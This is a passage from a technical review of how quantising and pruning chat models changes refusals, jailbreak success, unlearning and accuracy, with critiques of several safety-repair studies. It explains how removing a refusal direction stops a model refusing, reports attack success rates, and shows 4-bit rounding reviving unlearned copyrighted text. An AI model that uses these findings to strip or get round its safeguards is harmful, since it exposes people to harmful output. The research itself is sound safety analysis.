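The next question is what such errors change inside the model. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in the residual stream. To find it, one averages the stream's vectors over many harmful requests, does the same for harmless ones and subtracts the second average from the first. If $\hat r$ is this direction scaled to length 1, then replacing every vector $x$ with

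$$x-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x$$

removes it, and the model stops refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless ones.

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) looked for this direction in compressed copies of two Llama chat models. In every copy they tested, a single direction still controlled refusal. The table gives its cosine similarity to the direction in the original model. They calibrated Wanda on either harmless instructions or harmful requests that the model had refused.

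| Copy | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| AWQ | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Wanda, 50%, harmless calibration | 0.539 | 0.902 |
| Wanda, 50%, harmful calibration | 0.351 | 0.732 |
| Magnitude pruning, 50% | 0.337 | |

They argue that quantised models are safer than pruned ones because quantisation preserves the direction. Their evidence is weak because they report attack success rates only for the original and pruned models. The results for the Wanda copies also contradict the explanation. Attacks that add a disruptive string to the prompt succeeded 24% of the time against the Llama-2 copy with harmless calibration and 13% of the time against the copy with harmful calibration, even though the direction had changed more in the second copy. For Llama-3, the rates were 13% and 4%.

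Some of the low similarities may also come from the procedure, which computes a candidate direction at many blocks and token positions and keeps the most effective one. In the Llama-3 copy with a similarity of 0.902, the chosen direction came from the same block and token position as in the original. In all the other pruned copies in the table, the block or the token position had changed, so the comparison is between vectors from different places in the network.

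Compression can change a model's behaviour even when it leaves the direction intact. Suppose harmful requests average 10 along the direction and harmless ones 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If compression lowers every value by 3, the difference between the averages is still 8 and the direction is identical, but a harmful request that used to score 6 now scores 3, so the model answers it. This may be why Kadadekar found similarities above 0.97 even in copies that had lost most of their refusals.

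Kaya therefore measured positions along the original model's direction, just before the next token is generated. The real errors moved the two models as expected, down for Qwen2.5-3B and slightly up for Llama. But the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B moved even further down in the free-start test, and its MXFP4 version moved down nearly as far in the forced-start test, although behaviour didn't change in either case. Across 15 versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation between position and compliance was −0.44, which is not significant. Across 14 versions of Llama it was −0.54, which is barely significant, and the version with the largest drop in compliance had moved the opposite way from expected.

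Another internal measure was no more reliable. *Silent Alarm* tests how well words related to danger and refusal, read from a model's inner layers, separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound alarming. Rounding Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits lowered its score from 0.895 to 0.854, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of harmful replies fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%, although weaker recognition would suggest a rise.

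### Pruning a vision-language model

Pruning makes larger changes than rounding, so the parts of a model responsible for refusal might be easier to identify. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, tried this with LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which answers questions about images. They gave it 420 harmful inputs, with the harmful content in the text, in the image or in words within the image. A language model sorted the replies into coherent refusals, incoherent output and harmful compliance. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives refusals as a share of coherent replies.

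| Copy | Refusal | Incoherent | Compliance | Refusals among coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39% |
| Wanda, 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38% |
| Wanda, 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36% |
| Wanda, 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33% |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28% |
| 4-bit | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 35% |

Refusals fell sharply between 30% and 50% sparsity, from 31.7% to 22.0% of replies. Harmful compliance also fell, because more than a fifth of the output no longer made sense. Among coherent replies, the share of refusals declined at a nearly constant rate as sparsity increased, so the sharp drop was mostly due to incoherent output. A test that counted every failure to refuse as compliance would have wrongly shown compliance rising.

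Elluru and colleagues then used activation patching to look for the components behind refusal. They ran the model on a harmful input, replaced one component's output with its output for a matching harmless input, and measured how much the balance between words like "Sorry" and "Sure" changed. The projector, which converts image information into a form the language model can read, scored highest. Attention parts in blocks 13 to 16 and feed-forward parts in blocks 17 and 19 were also among the top seven.

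Pruning the 30 highest-scoring components tested whether these scores identify what refusal needs. It affected refusal about as much as pruning 30 random components. With half of the weights removed from the highest-scoring components, the model refused 32.5% of the harmful inputs, compared with an average of 32.6% over ten trials with random components. Pruning only the projector left refusals at 35.8%, although it had the highest score. Patching shows that a component carries information that can change the decision, but other components may carry the same information, like the duplicate blocks in the earlier example. A component may also still do its job after losing half of its weights, so the test doesn't show that the model could refuse without these components altogether.

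### A compact set of weights

Another study seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ability to write harmful replies depends on about 0.0005% to 0.001% of its weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

They collected harmful replies from jailbroken versions of each model and computed a signed score for every weight, its value times the slope of the loss on those replies:

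$$I_{ij}=W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

Deleting a weight changes it by $-W_{ij}$, so the loss changes by about $-I_{ij}$, the first-order term that Optimal Brain Damage drops. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 scores −0.1, so deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful reply less likely. Orgad and colleagues selected the weights with the most negative scores, excluded any that were also important for harmless instructions, and set the remaining selected weights to zero.

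The pruned models wrote far fewer harmful replies, even when an attack supplied the opening words or disabled refusal. Benchmark scores mostly held up, with the largest loss in following instructions. Pruning random weights of matching magnitude, or the weights ranked just below the selected ones, did not have this effect on harmful replies. Pruning weights chosen using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harm share part of the mechanism. The selected weights are necessary for harmful replies but not sufficient, because a model stops working when all its other weights are removed. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability to write harmful replies, so the underlying knowledge was still there.

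The two studies are compatible because they tested different behaviours at different scales. Elluru and colleagues pruned components with many millions of weights each and measured refusal. Orgad and colleagues deleted individual weights and measured the ability to write harmful text. They found this ability to be largely separate from refusal, since they could remove either one and leave the other intact. The small set of weights behind harmful replies is also spread over many layers, so it needn't be confined to a few components.

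Neither study shows that ordinary compression damages these weights in particular. Wanda and GPTQ aren't designed to target them, and damage to them would make a copy less harmful. It would also tend to make the copy refuse more harmless requests, as the pruned models did, including some for financial advice. The 4-bit Llama in Kaya's study changed in a similar way, complying less with jailbreaks and refusing more harmless requests that resembled them. No one has tested whether its rounding errors damaged the same kind of weight.

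### When rounding undoes fine-tuning

Rounding can also affect behaviour by reversing a late change to the weights. In unlearning, developers fine-tune a model to forget specific text, such as a copyrighted book. They change the weights very little to protect the model's other abilities. Common benchmarks for unlearning use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, whereas the learning rate in Llama-3-8B's training peaked at 0.0003.

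Whether such a change survives depends on where the weight lies on the grid. In the earlier example, the step was 0.057 and the weight 0.12 had the code 2. If fine-tuning raises this weight to 0.14, it lies 2.45 steps from zero and keeps the code 2, so the quantised model is unchanged. But the weight 0.31 is 5.43 steps from zero, close to a rounding boundary, and raising it to 0.316 changes its code from 5 to 6. *QUAIL* (2026) treats the loss of a small change as probabilistic. If weights are spread evenly between grid values, a change of size $\delta$, smaller than the step $\Delta$, alters the code with probability $\delta/\Delta$. At 8 bits the step is about a sixteenth as large as at 4 bits, so many more changes survive.

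Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the consequences in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They took a model trained on the Harry Potter novels and used several methods to make it forget them. Gradient ascent directly lowers the probability of the text, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the text as an example of what not to write. They combined each method with a term that protects other abilities, either further training on related material or a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. The scores measure how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the book, and 100 is a perfect match.

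| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, further training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent, further training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |

Unlearning still held in the 8-bit copies, but three of the four 4-bit copies could again reproduce much of the text. The fourth recovered little of the wording, but its score on questions about the novels rose from 2.9 to 33.7, close to the 36.8 of the 4-bit model that had not undergone unlearning. The model retrained without the novels shows that rounding doesn't create the knowledge. Another table in the paper gives somewhat higher full-precision scores for three of the methods, such as 23.8 instead of 13.0 for gradient ascent with a KL penalty.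 With those scores, the jumps are smaller but still large.

On average, the methods that protected other abilities left 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports lower figures for a set of news articles, 13% and 54%. Dividing Zhang and colleagues' word-for-word scores by the score of the full-precision original gives matching figures. But rounding also lowers the original's score, and the unlearned 4-bit copies recovered about 92% of the 4-bit original's score. AWQ and GPTQ copies gave nearly the same results as simple rounding.

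Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to weights that return to their old grid values. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) supports part of this explanation, reporting that more edits survive 4-bit rounding when unlearning makes larger changes in selected layers than when it spreads small ones over the whole model. But the explanation is incomplete. Suppose fine-tuning raises 1,000 weights by a hundredth of a grid step each. After rounding, about 990 are back at their old values and about ten are a full step higher, so the average rise is still a hundredth of a step. Rounding has added noise and concentrated the change in a few weights, but it hasn't cancelled the change.

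*Quantization-Robust Unlearning* attributes the text's return to this noise. In its account, the unlearned model sits in a narrow valley of the loss where it has forgotten the text, and rounding pushes it out. Kaya's controls could help decide between the two accounts. If shuffled or Gaussian errors of the same size also bring the text back in an unlearned model, weights returning to their old grid values can't be the main cause.

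Erasure of fine-tuning is also unlikely to explain changes in refusal generally. If rounding routinely undid safety training, 4-bit copies should refuse less often than their originals, but Kaya's Llama copy refused more. *Silent Alarm* describes a case where erasure might instead have restored refusal, in a version of Qwen3-4B whose refusal direction other developers had removed by editing the weights. At 4 bits, the model's internal separation of harmful from harmless prompts rose from 0.593 to 0.679, and the paper suggests that rounding had erased part of the edit. However, the model still refused none of the 313 prompts, and the share that received harmful replies fell only from 90.4% to 87.5%, a difference of nine replies.

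## Trials of methods that protect or restore behaviour

In a trial of a repair, developers apply a method during or after compression and measure the damaged behaviour again. They often report the share of the loss that the method recovered:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{compressed}-\text{repaired}}{\text{compressed}-\text{original}}$$

If the original complies with 5% of harmful requests, the compressed copy with 15% and the repaired copy with 7%, recovery is 80%. The calculation is only valid if all three models took the same test. If that test contains only harmful requests, a copy that refuses everything would score 150%. A trial therefore also has to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, and the repair should not use the test prompts. The developers of each method below also ran its trial, which is a reason for caution about all the results.

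### Calibration text with refusals

A simple protection is to include refusals in the calibration data. Chhabra and Khalili pruned two copies of each Llama chat model with Wanda. They included refusals in the calibration data for one copy and calibrated the other on harmless instructions. The refusals were Llama-2's replies to requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They tested the copies on 100 other AdvBench requests and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

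Calibrating on refusals made both models more resistant to disruptive strings, as described earlier. It also helped when the attacker changed the sampling settings and left out the chat template. These attacks succeeded 26% of the time against the Llama-2 copy calibrated on refusals, 32% against the one calibrated on harmless instructions and 27% against the original. For Llama-3, the rates were 8%, 12% and 5%. Average accuracy on five tests was only slightly lower, by 1.7 points for Llama-2 and 0.3 points for Llama-3. Chhabra and Khalili report no test of over-refusal, although a copy calibrated only on refusals might well decline more harmless requests.

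Quantisation methods that fine-tune a model as they round its weights can make it much less safe if the training examples are harmful. In the *Q-resafe* experiments, a 4-bit Llama-2-7B produced by one such method, AQLM, complied with 18.5% of harmful requests after training on ordinary conversations and 77.4% after training on ten harmful examples. Fine-tuning the uncompressed model on ten such examples also raised its rate, from 0.3% to 50.0%, which means that much of the damage comes from the fine-tuning.

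### Sensitive weights at 16 bits

*Q-resafe* also tested a protection method that needs no training. The method scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times the slope of the loss on calibration replies. It keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and quantises the rest to 4. The table shows how often attacks that vary the sampling settings succeeded against Llama-2-7B. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$.

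| Setting | Original | AWQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 8-bit | Critical weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 37.1% | 35.5% | 30.6% |
| Top-k, 200 | 18.2% | 35.0% | 34.1% | 18.4% |
| Top-p, 0.7 | 25.1% | 42.4% | 39.1% | 25.0% |

The protected copy almost matches the original, but it is probably larger than an ordinary 8-bit copy. By default the method treats 60% of the weights as critical. If it did so here, the copy averaged $0.6\times16+0.4\times4=11.2$ bits per weight.

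The losses it repairs are also hard to interpret. Elsewhere, the paper compares the 42.4% for 4-bit AWQ with 0.3% for the original, but the 0.3% was measured without the attack. The fair comparison is with 25.1%, the original's result under the attack. The 8-bit copy did almost as badly as the 4-bit one, whereas the refusal rates of the 8-bit files in Kadadekar's audit barely changed, so something other than rounding may have contributed to the losses.

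### Changing the objective

Most quantisation methods minimise only the error in the model's outputs. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds a contrastive loss, which generally rewards closeness to one reference and distance from another, and uses it to transform the model before rounding. The paper claims the best safety of the methods it compares when both weights and activations have 4 bits. *Q-realign* (2026) also combines quantisation with renewed safety training. An objective that rewards distance from unsafe outputs may make the model refuse more often than the original, so these methods also need tests of over-refusal.

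Quantisation-aware training has a different weakness, because it trains the weights on new text. Felicio found that it reduced flips less than KL divergence, and *Q-resafe* provides some evidence that it can make models less safe. The paper used LLM-QAT, a method of this kind, to train 4-bit copies of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on ordinary conversations. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.3% to 16.9% for Llama and from 9.2% to 20.7% for Gemma. The 4-bit Llama scored slightly higher than the original on MT-Bench, the graded conversation test (6.71 against 6.65).

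At 8 bits, the compliance rates were nearly as high (15.1% and 18.4%). Since rounding to 8 bits changes the weights far less than rounding to 4, the training is probably the main cause. Testing a 16-bit model fine-tuned on the same conversations would settle this, but the paper reports no such test. Developers who retrain a pruned model on ordinary text face the same risk, even if the retraining restores its test scores.

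### Patching a finished copy

Q-resafe's main method repairs a copy after quantisation. The original model and the quantised copy both answer a set of prompts, and the original's reply $y_w$ counts as better than the copy's reply $y_l$, whatever the two contain. The copy then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

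Here $\pi$ is the probability under the patched copy, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the copy before patching, $\beta$ is a small constant and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training updates only the weights with the highest safety scores, recomputes the scores every 1,000 steps and rounds the updates to the copy's format.

The original provides the preferred replies, but matching the original does not minimise the loss. Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. The loss keeps falling as $y_w$ becomes more likely relative to $y_l$, even after the copy gives $y_w$ a higher probability than the original does.

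The results for 4-bit copies of Llama-2-7B, with ordinary conversations as training data, look impressive.

| Model | Compliance with harmful requests | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 6.65 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 6.71 |
| AQLM | 18.5% | 6.40 |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 6.40 |
| Q-resafe | 1.8% | 7.14 |

After patching, Gemma-7B complied 10.1% of the time, close to the original model's 9.2%. Even at 2 bits, the patched Llama complied only 12.4% of the time, compared with 37% to 82% for the other methods. Patching used ordinary conversations and testing used AdvBench prompts, so the test prompts were held out. A separate trial used harmful training examples, which also came from AdvBench.

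The patched copy scores higher on MT-Bench than the original, so the training did more than undo the effect of rounding. The paper doesn't report over-refusal, such as declining harmless requests that contain alarming words. Its two tests of usefulness, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, measure general helpfulness and are unlikely to reveal it.

The trial also gives little support to the idea that safety depends on a small set of weights. Updating every weight gave a compliance rate of 1.6% and took 2.1 GPU hours. Updating the top 60% gave 1.8% in 1.2 hours, and updating the top 20% gave 13.9% in 0.5 hours. MT-Bench scores were also highest when every weight was updated, so selecting weights saved time but didn't improve the result. On a copy quantised with LLM-QAT, ordinary DPO did as well as Q-resafe (1.5% against 1.6%) but took 9.6 hours instead of 1.2. The preference pairs therefore seem to account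 for most of the recovery.

### Strengthening the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili's repair for pruned models needs no training. They take the refusal direction $r$ from the original model and change the two matrices in one block that write to the residual stream:

$$W\leftarrow W+\alpha\,r\,r^{\top}W$$

The constant $\alpha$ is 0.02 for attention and 0.01 for the feed-forward part. The change multiplies whatever the matrix writes along $r$ by $1+\alpha\lVert r\rVert^2$ and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. If this factor is 1.5, a matrix that wrote 4 along $r$ for a harmful request and −2 for a harmless one writes 6 and −3 after the repair. In principle, the method can therefore restore refusals without making the model decline harmless requests, but Chhabra and Khalili report no test of this.

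The largest relative improvement was in the Llama-2 copy calibrated on harmless instructions, where the success rate of disruptive strings fell by 41%, from 24% to about 14%. The original model's rate was 9%. The copy pruned by magnitude improved less. Without any attack, its compliance with harmful requests fell from 60% to about 48%, compared with 16% for the original, and one kind of attack succeeded slightly more often after the repair. Accuracy on the five ability tests changed by at most 2 points.

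Scoring by refusal phrases favours this method, because strengthening the direction could add an apology to a reply that still complies. Some of the requests used to find the direction also came from AdvBench, the source of the test prompts. The repair takes up very little memory because it fills in the zeros of just two matrices, which in Llama-2-7B is about 1% of all the zeros that pruning created.

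### Perplexity recovers faster than accuracy

Repairs aimed at general ability often improve perplexity far more than test scores. When Chen and colleagues removed five blocks from Llama-3-8B, chosen by Block Influence, their iterative rescaling method reversed 70% of the increase in perplexity. Accuracy on MMLU rose only from 57.6% to 59.0%. If the original model scores about 65%, as in the ScaleBITS experiments, the method recovered less than a fifth of the lost accuracy. ReplaceMe's fitted matrix and the retrained models of Gromov and colleagues showed a similar contrast.

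Thomas studied this contrast in languages other than English, using 3-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The repair, Language-Conditional Dequantization, leaves the quantised weights $W_q$ unchanged and adds a small correction for the language of the prompt:

$$\hat y=W_qx+\frac1r A_\ell B_\ell x$$

For each language $\ell$, the narrow matrices $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ have rank $r=2$. They add 0.12% more parameters, which take up about 7 MB. Thomas trained them to predict 256 samples of web text in that language, which took up to 20 minutes on one graphics processor. A program has to identify the language of each prompt and switch to the matching correction.

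| Model and language | Perplexity: original, 3-bit, repaired | Recovery | Accuracy: original, 3-bit, repaired | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Japanese | 11.3, 34.2, 18.2 | 70% | 52.1%, 30.7%, 36.7% | 28% |
| Qwen, Korean | 8.0, 27.9, 13.0 | 75% | 50.0%, 28.1%, 35.9% | 36% |
| Llama, Japanese | 15.5, 43.2, 23.0 | 73% | 41.6%, 30.4%, 31.9% | 13% |

Averaged over eight languages, the repair reversed 64% of Qwen's increase in perplexity and recovered 28% of its lost accuracy on the translated MMLU. For Llama the figures were 69% and 17%. Qwen's perplexity in Arabic was still 1.7 times the original model's after repair, a larger increase than in English without repair (1.35 times).

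Thomas attributes the contrast to where the errors occur. The largest errors are in the later blocks of Qwen but in the early and middle blocks of Llama, where they can disturb many later steps. In a test of this idea, correcting only the first half of Llama's blocks recovered 10 points more perplexity than correcting all of them, but only 9.5% of the lost accuracy instead of 17%. Thomas takes this as evidence of two separate kinds of damage. However, if early errors held accuracy back, concentrating the repair on early blocks should have helped accuracy. The perplexity results are also unstable. Correcting all blocks recovered 76% of Llama's loss in Chinese in the main experiment but 22% in this one.

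A simpler explanation is that the corrections partly adapt the model to web text. Thomas trained them on web text and measured perplexity on other samples from the same collection. The same training might lower the uncompressed model's perplexity too, so some of the measured recovery may not come from repairing rounding error. The trial can't rule this out because Thomas didn't apply the corrections to the original models.

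A comparison with LQER, another developer's method, fits this explanation. LQER approximates the difference between the original and rounded weights directly, without training. With the same number of added parameters, it reversed 5.5% of the rise in Qwen's perplexity and recovered 13.0% of its lost accuracy. Thomas's method reversed about twelve times as much of the rise in perplexity but recovered only twice as much accuracy.

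A single correction trained on four languages together recovered nearly as much perplexity on average as separate corrections for each language (64.6% against 65.4%). The separate corrections did 3 to 9 points better in Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but 16 points worse in French. The method was less effective on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it recovered only 8.5% of the lost accuracy. Larger corrections with longer training made that model worse in every language. Thomas didn't test refusals.

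### Pruning for safety

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) use pruning itself as the repair, deleting weights that they associate with unsafe replies. They collect replies from the model, label them safe or unsafe with the classifier Llama Guard 4 and keep 32 varied examples of each kind. They then compute Wanda's score for every weight on each set and divide the unsafe score by the safe one. The method removes 10% of the weights in the component with the highest total, recomputes the scores and repeats until about 3% of the model is gone. A beam search follows several sequences of deletions at once and keeps the best.

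The next table shows the results for Mistral-7B. A language model graded usefulness from 1 to 10. The safety instruction is a 775-token prompt that tells the model to put safety first.

| Version | Unsafe replies | Over-refusal | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Safety instruction | 0.0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| 3% pruned everywhere, one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
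| Pruned step by step | 1.7% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Beam search | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

Removing 3% of the weights uniformly in one pass ruined the model, although Wanda had deleted half of LLaMA-7B's weights with a loss of about six points of accuracy. The formula suggests a reason. In the ratio of two Wanda scores, the weight cancels out:

$$\frac{\lvert W_{ij}\rvert\,\lVert X_j\rVert_{\text{unsafe}}}{\lvert W_{ij}\rvert\,\lVert X_j\rVert_{\text{safe}}}=\frac{\lVert X_j\rVert_{\text{unsafe}}}{\lVert X_j\rVert_{\text{safe}}}$$

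All weights that multiply the same input therefore get almost the same score, regardless of their size, so the method can delete weights that Wanda would protect. The step-by-step version limits the harm by pruning only selected components. In the three Mistral models tested, these were always attention output matrices and final feed-forward matrices.

Beam search lowered unsafe replies by 21.6 points but raised over-refusal by 23.3 points. Much of the gain therefore comes from refusing more often. On the harmful test prompts, the refusal rate rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, far more than unsafe replies fell, so the pruned model must also refuse many prompts that the original had answered safely. In an 8-bit copy of Mistral-7B, unsafe replies fell from 20.7% to 3.8%, and over-refusal rose from 21.0% to 41.0%. The 8-bit copy had been no less safe than the original, so the method didn't restore anything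 that compression had damaged.

The trade-off varies between models. In two larger Mistral models, over-refusal rose by only about 8 points, while unsafe replies fell by 12 to 20 points. In a Llama-3 variant whose safety training had been weakened by fine-tuning, unsafe replies fell from 20.2% to 3.7% and over-refusal fell from 43.0% to 24.3%. Usefulness dropped in every model. Si and colleagues found no near-duplicates between the pruning prompts and the test prompts, but they used the same classifier to choose what to prune and to judge the result.

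### Repair or a few more bits

Repairs often take little computation. Pruning Mistral-7B step by step took 455 seconds and 18 GB of memory, and Q-resafe's patch took 1.2 GPU hours. Testing takes more effort, because each method can change behaviour that compression had left intact.

For anyone with a gigabyte or two to spare, the simpler remedy is to choose a file quantised with more bits. This needs no examples of good behaviour and brings the copy closer to the original in every respect. For Llama 3 8B, moving from Q4_K_M to Q6_K adds 1.56 GiB and reduces the share of changed tokens from 8.1% to 4.0%. No GGUF copy at Q5_K_M or above failed Kadadekar's safety checks.

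The choice is less clear for other languages. Thomas's corrections for eight languages take up less than 60 MB, while a fourth bit for every weight would add about 0.4 GB to a 3-billion-parameter model. That bit would remove three quarters of the squared rounding error by the usual approximation, whatever the language. Thomas didn't test a 4-bit copy, so we don't know how much of the lost accuracy it would recover.

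## Measurements of released files and hosted services

In most of the studies so far, researchers made the compressed copies themselves, but people who run a model usually download a file that someone else quantised or send requests to a company that hosts the model. *PRISM* lists GGUF files for seven models. Only the Qwen3-8B files came from the model's developer, and the files for the other six models came from three independent uploaders.

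Anyone with the original weights can compare them directly with a downloaded file. Users of a hosted service see only its replies and sometimes its token probabilities.

### How llama.cpp compares a file with its original

llama.cpp makes the comparison in two passes. The first runs the 16-bit model over a text and saves its score for every vocabulary token at every position, which takes 37 GiB for Llama 3 on the standard Wikipedia sample. The second runs the copy over the same text and compares its scores with the saved ones.

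Besides KL divergence, the program reports how much the probability of the correct token changed. If rounding only added noise, large rises and large falls would be equally common. The table gives the 1st and 99th percentiles of the change for Llama 3 8B, in percentage points.

| Format | 1st percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | −3.7 | +3.5 |
| Q6_K | −6.8 | +6.4 |
| Q4_K_M | −19.6 | +12.1 |
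| Q2_K | −87.2 | +25.9 |

At 8 and 6 bits the changes look like noise, but at 4 bits the large falls outweigh the large rises.

KL figures are least reliable for the copies closest to the original. llama.cpp stores the original's scores as 16-bit integers to save space, and comparing the 16-bit model with its own stored scores gives a KL divergence of 0.00055, which is 41% of the figure for Q8_0. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports a similar problem in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For two nearly lossless 8-bit models, PyTorch's standard function understated the mean KL divergence by 19.0% and 4.4%, and gave impossible negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens.

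The result also depends on the program that runs the model and the text used to test it. *QDA* (2026) scores each copy while the server program vLLM runs it, so the score includes errors from vLLM's low-precision arithmetic. *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, by localbench, measures KL divergence on about 250,000 tokens in six categories, including code, tool calls and non-Latin scripts, to reflect ordinary use more closely than Wikipedia text does.

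### The importance matrix

Two files named Q4_K_M can contain different weights, because llama.cpp can quantise with or without calibration data. It stores the calibration results in an importance matrix. To make one, llama.cpp runs sample text through the model and adds up the squared activations at each input of each weight matrix. The quantiser then tries to minimise the weighted error

$$\sum_j \overline{a_j^2}\,(\hat w_j-w_j)^2$$

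where $\overline{a_j^2}$ is the average squared activation at input $j$. Like Wanda's score, the formula ignores correlations between inputs.

For the four weights from the first rounding example (0.12, −0.07, 0.31 and −0.40), a step of 0.057 gives a total squared error of 0.00079 and a step of 0.062 gives 0.00086, so the first step is better without calibration. If the third input has an average squared activation of 10 and the others have 1, the weighted error is 0.0061 with the first step and 0.0009 with the second, because 0.31 is exactly five steps of 0.062. Calibration therefore favours the second step, which stores 0.31 exactly but increases the error on −0.40.

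In llama.cpp's measurements on Llama 3 8B, using an importance matrix reduced KL divergence by 10% for Q4_K_M, 26% for the slightly smaller Q4_K_S and 25% for Q2_K, without changing the file sizes.

Qwen advises choosing calibration text that represents the intended use. Some uploaders describe the text they used. According to *Importance matrix (imatrix) for Qwen3.8-27B*, that matrix was computed from 131,000 tokens, about 55% of them from records of a model writing code and calling tools. A user who cares about refusals would want to know whether the text contains any. Chat markers also matter, because llama.cpp recognises them in calibration text only if whoever computes the matrix sets an option. Otherwise, the model processes a recorded conversation as ordinary text.

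The formats have little formal documentation. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) notes that nobody has explicitly set out the design decisions behind the K formats, and Kurt notes that advice on using them has spread through GitHub discussions and informal benchmarks.

### When accuracy rises because a model stops discriminating

In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar and colleagues made five llama.cpp copies of each of five base models and ran them on four question sets. The clearest warning is Llama-3.1-8B's result on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Total variation here compares the next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt.

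| Format | Accuracy | Answers that flipped | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.3% | | |
| Q8_0 | 44.6% | 2.3% | 0.027 |
| Q6_K | 47.6% | 11.4% | 0.040 |
| Q4_K | 47.3% | 10.6% | 0.059 |
| Q4_0 | 59.9% | 61.7% | 0.233 |
| Q2_K | 62.2% | 72.3% | 0.262 |

Accuracy rose by 18 points to 62.2% at 2 bits, but answering "true" to every question would give exactly the same score. On CausalBench, a test of causal reasoning, the original and all its copies gave the same answer to every question, so no answers flipped, although total variation again reached 0.262.

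Qamar and colleagues also found that Q4_0, an older format that treats all matrices alike, had about four times the total variation of Q4_K at nearly the same size. llama.cpp's figures suggest a smaller gap in the same direction. Its Q4_0 file has 2.3 times the KL divergence of Q4_K_M, which by the square-root rule corresponds to about 1.5 times as many flips. Qamar and colleagues probably found a larger gap because they measured only one position per question. Total variation for the Q4_0 copy was between 0.215 and 0.233 on all four question sets, so it may mostly reflect how the copy handles the end of a fixed prompt.

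### Files that people download

Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 published builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. The files came from several publishers and ranged from about 2 to 10 bits per weight. The researchers measured KL divergence on Wikipedia text and ran benchmarks of programming, mathematics, tool use and instruction following.

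Across all files, those with higher divergence from the original model tended to have lower average scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. But among the files closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 (17 Qwen files) and −0.24 (16 Devstral files), and neither was significant. Using perplexity or agreement on the most likely token instead of divergence gave the same result, as did testing on longer contexts or on text from model replies.

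This result follows partly from the method, because they drew the line between close and damaged files where the correlation stopped being significant. As a check, they kept every file that scored at least 99% of the original's average, and the correlations were −0.07 and −0.23. That rule also leaves little variation in scores for KL divergence to explain. With only 16 to 22 files per group, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected.

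Their explanation is better supported. Among the files closest to the original, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of flipped answers for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, but no significant correlation with the share of flips that were improvements. It is therefore useful for predicting which of several good files will behave most like the original, but poor for predicting which will score highest. None of the benchmarks tested refusals.

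They also tested whether KL divergence predicts which of two files will solve a given programming problem. When only one of the two solved a problem, it was the file with the lower divergence just 42% to 49% of the time. However, all five comparisons included the same file, published by ByteShape, the researchers' employer. If that file diverges more than the other files but solves more problems, picking the file with the lower divergence will fail in all five comparisons for the same reason.

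### Developers' own low-bit releases

When a developer releases a low-bit file, users know who quantised the model but not necessarily which version the developer tested. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss have 4-bit expert weights, and their safety results apply to the released files only if the developers tested the models at that precision.

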